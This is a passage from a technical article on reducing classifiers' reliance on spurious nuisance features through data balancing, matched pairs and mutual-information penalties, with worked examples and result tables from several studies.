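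Generated partners also need their labels checked. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, a person compares each edited image with the original and decides whether to use it. An automatic alternative uses a mask of the stable feature's location to measure whether the edit changed mostly that feature or mostly the rest of the image. The experiments include a control that accepts images at random, to separate the benefit of screening from the benefit of having more images. When an edit meant to change the class changes only the nuisance, a related procedure in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

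### Checking the matches

Three checks can catch many of these faults before anyone trains the final classifier. The table shows the results they would give on the 90% environment of Colored MNIST. The fourth row assumes that the representation encodes both features perfectly, and the last row assumes that colour always agrees with the label.

| Situation | Label predicted from the representation after matching | Distance to partner | Pairs with the same true colour |
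|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect representation of colour | 50% | Zero | 100% |
| 10% of colours misread | 50% | Zero | 50% |
| Shape encoded, colour ignored | 50% | Zero | 18% |
| Colour and shape encoded | 50% | Zero | 100% |
| No overlap | 100% | Large | 0% |

The simplest check is to train a small classifier to predict the label from the nuisance representation, once on the original data and once on the matched pairs. Accuracy should fall to chance after matching. If it doesn't, the matches are too distant or the data lack overlap. But chance accuracy only shows that the features in the representation are balanced, so this check can't detect misread colours or a representation of the wrong feature.

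The loss before matching can reveal stable features in the representation. The best accuracy is 90% whether the representation encodes colour alone or colour and shape, because the best rule follows colour either way, but the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.33 with colour alone and 0.28 with both. For photographs, nobody knows what loss the background alone would give, but a practitioner can hold the background roughly constant. If the representation still separates cows from camels among pictures that all show the same kind of pasture, it probably encodes something about the animals.

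Both members of a pair should be in the training data or both in the test data. Otherwise, a test example's closest neighbour in the training data may be its own partner, which has the opposite label. A flexible classifier could then score below 50%, which could hide a remaining correlation.

Match distances are easiest to interpret when compared with the distance from each anchor to its nearest neighbour with the same label. If the partner is much farther away than that neighbour, suitable partners are scarce in that region. The average can hide this when the problem affects only a tenth of the anchors, as with the blue digits, so it is better to look at the largest distances and at each label separately. The average signed difference between cows and camels in each coordinate shows the systematic drift that Abadie and Imbens describe. Heavy use of a few examples as partners is another sign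 of poor overlap. None of these checks detects a nuisance that the representation leaves out, and coordinates unrelated to the label can make good matches look distant.

The most informative check is to record the true background colour for a few hundred matched pairs and count how many pairs agree. With 200 pairs, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. Typical anchors and exceptions should be counted separately, because errors mostly affect the typical ones. As the table shows, this check detects misread colours and a representation that encodes only shape, but it misses one that encodes both shape and colour, because those pairs have the same colour.

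A full comparison also detects that case. One classifier is trained with partners chosen by the learned representation, and another with partners chosen by the recorded nuisance. On Colored MNIST, if the representation encodes both colour and digit shape, the first classifier has nothing useful to learn, while the second can reach 75% accuracy. Wang and colleagues report matching on true colour only for the ten-class digits, not for the two-class version with the low score. The comparison requires nuisance labels for enough examples to train on, and both classifiers may still rely on a second nuisance that nobody recorded.

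## When a perfect match still lets the nuisance in

A classifier can learn to use the nuisance even when every anchor has a partner with exactly the same nuisance value. A theorem by Wang and colleagues seems to rule this out, but it depends on premises that may not hold.

### Why balanced data should be safe

The theorem concerns a classifier's average cross-entropy loss Lᵉ in an environment e. The best classifier of an environment is the one that outputs the true label probabilities there. The theorem states that the best classifier on balanced data has a lower worst-case loss than the best classifier of any other environment. It has three premises:

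- **Unchanged mechanism.** As before, p(x | y, z) is the same in every environment.
- **Diverse environments.** Whenever label and nuisance are correlated in an environment, its best classifier does worse somewhere else than guessing all m labels with equal probability.
- **Conditional independence.** On balanced data, label and nuisance are independent given the input. Once we have seen the photograph, learning the true background tells us nothing more about the animal.

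Guessing costs log m in every environment. The balanced classifier's loss differs from this by the average of log( pᴮ(y) / pᴮ(y | x) ). Conditional independence lets us replace pᴮ(y | x) with pᴮ(y | x, z), and balance lets us replace pᴮ(y) with pᴮ(y | z). Bayes' rule then turns the ratio into pᴮ(x | z) / p(x | y, z). Since the mechanism is unchanged, the inputs for a given label and nuisance follow p(x | y, z) in the new environment too, and so

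Lᵉ = log m − E[ KL( p(x | y, z) ‖ pᴮ(x | z) ) ]

where the expectation is over the labels and nuisance values of environment e. The divergence is never negative, so the balanced classifier never does worse than guessing. By the diversity premise, the best classifier of every correlated environment does worse than guessing somewhere.

This result is weaker than "lowest worst-case loss" suggests, because it covers only classifiers that are the best in some environment. The proof also omits environments where label and nuisance are independent but some labels are more common than others. If camels are harder to recognize than cows, training on extra camels can lower the loss in the worst environment, which is one full of camels. The theorem holds if all labels are equally common in every environment, but Wang and colleagues allow the frequencies to vary.

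Conditional independence is the premise that fails most easily. It holds automatically if the input shows the nuisance exactly, as the colour of a digit does in Colored MNIST. Wang and colleagues derive it from the assumption that separate functions recover the label and the nuisance from the input, each with its own independent noise. (Strictly, the two noise terms have to be independent once the input is known.)

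### A feature that mixes label and nuisance

The brightness of an animal's coat in a photograph depends on the species and on how much light the ground reflects. This makes it a *mixed feature*, one that depends on label and nuisance together. Puli and colleagues study an artificial case with two such features. The label y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and

z = a(2y − 1) + noise of variance 1

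x₁ = y − z + noise of variance 9

x₂ = y + z + noise of variance 0.01

The classifier receives only x₁ and x₂. The number a, which sets the relation between nuisance and label, is 0.5 in training and −0.9 at test.

In the training environment, the inputs of each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best rule therefore compares a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ with a threshold, and the weights are Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class averages. Here δ = (0, 2), the variances are 10 and 1.01, and the covariance is −1. The weights are then in the ratio 1 to 10, which gives the score

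x₁ + 10x₂ = 11y + 9z + noise

At test time, z averages −0.9 for label 1 and 0.9 for label 0. The average score for label 1 is therefore 5.2 below that for label 0 (11 − 9 × 1.8 = −5.2). Within each class, the score's standard deviation is about 9.5, and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. The accuracy is Φ(−2.6/9.5), or 39%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Puli and colleagues measured the same accuracy for a network trained in the ordinary way.

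On perfectly balanced data, z keeps its overall variance of 1.25 but has no relation to the label. If we treat it as normally distributed, δ is (1, 1), the variances are 10.25 and 1.26, and the covariance is −1.25. The best score becomes

x₁ + 4.58x₂ = 5.58y + 3.58z + noise

The nuisance remains even after a perfect match. At test time, the gap between the classes is 5.58 − 3.58 × 1.8, or about −0.87, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The accuracy is 46%, worse than chance.

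The nuisance cancels in the plain sum x₁ + x₂, which leaves 2y plus noise of variance 9.01. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1/3.0), or 63%, whatever the value of a. The table shows all three rules in three environments.

| Rule | Training (a = 0.5) | Balanced | Test (a = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the training data | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| Best on balanced data | 84% | 71% | 46% |
| x₁ + x₂ | 63% | 63% | 63% |

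The balanced classifier relies on x₂ because z adds only a little noise on balanced data. The standard deviation around the label is 1.1 for x₂ and 3.2 for x₁. Used alone, x₂ would be right 67% of the time, more often than the sum of x₁ and x₂. Cancelling z completely would require giving x₁ as much weight as x₂, which would add far more noise than it removed. Training on balanced data doesn't penalize the classifier for leaving some of z in, since z is never negatively correlated with the label there.

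Both members of a matched pair have the same z, so x₂ is about 1 higher in the example with label 1, and the pair correctly shows that a higher x₂ goes with label 1. But at test the classifier receives one example at a time, and it cannot determine whether a high x₂ comes from the label or from the nuisance. An x₂ of 1 is consistent with both y = 1, z = 0 and y = 0, z = 1. Knowing z would resolve the ambiguity, so conditional independence fails.

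This failure requires noise, because without it x₁ + x₂ would determine the label exactly and the balanced classifier would make no mistakes. It also requires a strong reversal. The balanced rule falls below 50% accuracy only when a is less than −0.78, compared with −0.61 for the rule learned from the training data. Puli and colleagues give a similar example with a continuous label, in which the balanced predictor does worse than ignoring the input once the relationship between nuisance and label shifts far enough in either direction. Their formula gives limits of about −1.6 and 5.6, somewhat wider than the −1 and 5 they state.

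### Representations that leave the nuisance nothing to add

To restore the guarantee, Puli and colleagues replace the input x with an *uncorrelating representation* r(x), meaning that label and nuisance are independent given r(x) on balanced data. The earlier derivation then works with r(x) in place of x, so in every environment with the same label frequencies, predicting from r(x) with the balanced probabilities gives a loss no higher than predicting from the label frequencies alone.

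The sum x₁ + x₂, the difference x₂ − x₁ and any constant are all uncorrelating. The difference contains only nuisance and noise, so it and the constant satisfy the guarantee but are useless. A further criterion is needed to choose a good uncorrelating representation. Suppose the others add nothing about the label once one such representation and the nuisance are known. Puli and colleagues prove that this representation performs at least as well as all the others in every environment. Any uncorrelating representation that is equally informative about the label on balanced data performs equally well. For example, either a cut-out of the animal or its number of legs would be enough to tell cows from penguins.

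This suggests balancing the data, then looking for the uncorrelating representation that best predicts the label. Puli and colleagues first considered maximizing the log-probability of the correct label minus a penalty on the mutual information between label and nuisance given r(x). Training can get stuck with this objective because the penalty is zero when r(x) contains only nuisance and noise. Adding a little information about the label can then increase the penalty more than it increases the log-probability.

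They therefore use a stricter penalty and maximize

E[ log p(y | r(x)) ] − λ · I( [y, r(x)] ; z )

where I is the mutual information between the nuisance and the pair formed by label and representation. It is zero only if this pair is independent of the nuisance, which rules out representations of the background alone. A second network, the *critic*, estimates I by learning to distinguish real combinations of y, r(x) and z from combinations in which z comes from another example. The classifier and the critic train in alternation, and all the experiments use λ = 1. Puli and colleagues balance the data by weighting or by generating new examples, but the penalty should work with matched batches too, since a matching program already has a representation of the nuisance to use as z.

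### What the penalty costs

The stricter penalty can discard useful information. For example, if an animal's markings are visible only in daylight, a good classifier uses them by day and makes uncertain predictions at night. Its output therefore depends on the light, which the penalty discourages.

Puli and colleagues construct such a case. In it, z is normally distributed with mean 0, and the input consists of the sign of z and a mark b. When z is negative, b agrees with the label 90% of the time. Otherwise b is random. The full input is uncorrelating because it includes the sign of z, and the size of z doesn't matter. On balanced data, a classifier using the full input can reach 70% accuracy. A representation that satisfies the stricter condition must have the same relation to the label for both signs of z. Since it can't contain any information about the label when z is positive, it can't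 contain any when z is negative either, and the classifier can only guess.

The table gives test accuracy in the four experiments by Puli and colleagues. Each experiment has a strong correlation in training and the reverse correlation at test. The reference is x₁ + x₂ for the normal variables, the limit for colour-blind models for the digits, and a model trained on images with independent backgrounds for the birds.

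| Data | Ordinary training | Weights and penalty | Generated data and penalty | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal variables | 39% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
| Coloured digits (0 and 1) | 10% | 75% | 68% | 75% |
| Birds on land or water | 66% | 83% | about chance | 90% |
| Chest X-rays | 37% | 61% | 41% | none |

These figures are for balancing and the penalty together, so they do not show how much the penalty contributed. The penalty was probably unnecessary for the digits, since the colour is plainly visible. The X-ray result is a clear improvement, but Puli and colleagues consider it too low for clinical use.

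For the normal variables, the networks with the penalty scored 71% on held-out training data, 66 to 67% on balanced data and 58% on test data. A representation free of the nuisance would have scored about the same on all three. The penalty therefore reduced the networks' use of the nuisance but did not eliminate it.

### Balancing under different causal graphs

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) examine more generally the kinds of data that balancing can repair. They describe each task with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and divide the input into a stable part, a part that depends only on the nuisance, and a mixed part.

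Balancing provably works if two conditions hold on balanced data. The stable part of the input must be independent of the nuisance within each label, and the rest of the input must not help predict the label once the stable part is known. The best classifier on balanced data then has the same loss in all environments that differ only in how the nuisance is linked to the label. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

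Schrouff and colleagues also call this classifier optimal in every such environment, which can't be literally true, because following the colour beats following the shape in the 90% environment of Colored MNIST. But their conditions do imply a stronger result than Wang and colleagues' theorem. The balanced distribution is one of the environments, and no classifier has a lower loss there than this one. A classifier with that same loss in every environment therefore has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and the argument doesn't need the diversity premise.

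Three of the four cases use handwritten digits, and the fourth uses product reviews. In the digit cases, the network classifies whether a digit is at least 5, and the nuisance is a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image. Before balancing, the strip is red in 95% of the images with label 0 and 10% of those with label 1. The table shows accuracy on data like the training data and on test data without the spurious correlations. The last column shows the accuracy of a linear classifier predicting the nuisance from the network's last hidden layer, where 0.5 is chance.

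| Case | Like the training data | Test data | Worst group | Nuisance decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, not balanced | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Simple, balanced | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Second nuisance left unbalanced | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Mixed feature | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Input causes the label | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

In the simple case, the label affects the digit's shape, the nuisance affects the strip, and no part of the image depends on both. Balancing works here. The network is about as accurate on the test data as on its training distribution, and the nuisance can no longer be decoded.

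For the mixed feature, the strip has one colour if the label *or* the nuisance is 1 and another if both are 0. The second colour is therefore perfect evidence for label 0, even on balanced data. The 0.00 exaggerates the harm, because the test images change how the strip's colour is set as well as the correlation. In those images the colour depends on the nuisance alone, so digits with label 1 can have the colour that always meant label 0 in training. If the colour were still set as in training, every group would score at least 0.61, since an average of 0.90 over four equally common groups requires it.

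The same kind of cue still does some harm when the mechanism stays fixed. If it were the only input, the best balanced classifier would give label 1 a probability of 2/3 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. If the nuisance is then 1 for more than 89% of the examples with label 0 in a new environment, the cue is present in nearly every example, and the classifier's average loss is higher than that of guessing.

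Schrouff and colleagues also added a penalty that makes the outputs for the two nuisance values similar within each label. At medium strength, it greatly improved worst-group accuracy for the mixed feature but changed little in the simple case. By their analysis, this penalty would be enough in both cases without any balancing.

### A second nuisance

In the third case, a green cross appears at the top left or top right of each image, and its position is also correlated with the label. Schrouff and colleagues balanced the strip but not the cross. This breaks the premise that the mechanism p(x | y, z) is unchanged, because when z records only the strip, p(x | y, z) includes how often the cross is on the left for each label, and that can change.

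Balancing one nuisance can make a classifier rely more on another. Suppose three cues are independent given the label, and the strip is right 90% of the time, the cross 80% and the digit's shape 75%. The best classifier on the original data weights each cue by its log-odds, which are 2.2, 1.4 and 1.1. Any two cues outweigh the third, so the classifier follows the majority. Balancing the strip reduces its weight to zero. The cross then outweighs the shape, so the classifier follows the cross every time.

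The table shows the accuracy of both classifiers, and of one trained on data with both nuisances balanced, when a correlation reverses.

| What reverses at test | Original data | Strip balanced | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip only | 63.5% | 80% | 75% |
| Cross only | 73.5% | 20% | 75% |
| Strip and cross | 21.5% | 20% | 75% |

If only the cross reverses, balancing the strip turns a tolerable classifier into a very bad one. A validation set balanced for the strip alone would not reveal this, since a classifier that follows the cross scores 80% on it.

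The experiment also supports this conclusion, but it is harder to interpret. Worst-group accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.84 without the cross. But the network scored only 0.77 even on data like its training data, where predicting from the cross should be right about 85% of the time at the stated rates. Poor training may therefore account for part of the shortfall.

When Schrouff and colleagues applied their penalty in this case, worst-group accuracy fell to chance. They suspect that the network then relied entirely on the cross, which would mean that suppressing one shortcut had led it to use another. The penalty alone doesn't explain this, because the digit's shape is independent of the strip within each label, so a network that used only the shape would incur no penalty. A more direct test would be to move the cross in the test images and count how many predictions change.

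One remedy is to include both nuisances in the representation used for matching, but each added nuisance makes close matches harder to find. Photographs probably contain many more than two, since Yang and colleagues collected 124 kinds of cue in 2025.

### When the input causes the label

The animal in front of a camera determines what the photograph shows, but in other tasks the input influences the label, as when readers judge a product review helpful because of its text. Schrouff and colleagues added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in such reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". A hidden factor influenced both the suffix and the helpfulness label.

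Balancing can create a new correlation in this kind of data. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half have a favourable hidden factor, which the suffix reveals. A review is helpful with probability 0.9 if it is detailed and the factor is favourable, 0.5 if only one of these holds, and 0.1 if neither does. Before balancing, half the reviews with each suffix are detailed.

Helpful reviews with the unfavourable suffix are scarce, and 83% of them are detailed. Balancing gives these reviews more weight, so detailed reviews then make up 60% of all reviews with the unfavourable suffix, compared with 40% of those with the favourable one. The stable feature is now correlated with the nuisance. The best classifier on the balanced data uses this correlation, and gives a detailed review a 70% or 79% chance of being helpful, depending on the suffix.

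The mechanism p(x | y, z) isn't fixed either, because it depends on how the suffix relates to the hidden factor. If the suffix became random in a new environment, the share of detailed reviews among helpful reviews with the unfavourable suffix would fall from 83% to 70%.

In the experiment, the balanced classifier was nonetheless fairly robust, with an accuracy of 0.57 on data like its training data and 0.58 on test data without the correlation. A classifier trained with only the two labels balanced scored 0.56 on that test data and 0.66 on data where the suffix was still useful. Because the 0.66 includes the benefit of using the suffix, Schrouff and colleagues make an unfair comparison when they set it against the balanced classifier's accuracy and conclude that robustness reduced accuracy.

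Combining balancing with a penalty that makes the output independent of the suffix gives better evidence that balancing is not optimal here. In the original data, the stable part of the text is independent of the suffix, so the penalty doesn't affect it. In balanced data the two are correlated, so the penalty also removes useful information. In the experiments, the penalty made accuracy nearly constant across environments when training used the original data. With balanced data, medium strengths of the penalty made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was also lower overall. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend the penalty without balancing for tasks of this kind.

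### Telling the causes apart

Usually nobody knows the causal graph, so Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer the cause of a failure on CelebA, with blond hair as the label and the person's sex as the nuisance. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67, still well below the average of 0.84. Starting from a pretrained network raised worst-group accuracy only to 0.73, which suggested to them that poor features were not the main problem.

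They then trained on the original data with the penalty. They expected accuracy to level off if the cause was a mixed feature, and worst-group accuracy to drop sharply if it was a second nuisance. Worst-group accuracy fell to 0.15, so they concluded that a second nuisance was probably involved.

The evidence for this is thin. The 0.15 had a standard deviation of 0.17, and no other recorded attribute was strongly correlated with both hair colour and sex after balancing. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.6% with a balanced set only slightly larger than the 4,096 pictures used in this test, so differences in the network and its training could explain much of the gap that Schrouff and colleagues attribute to the data.
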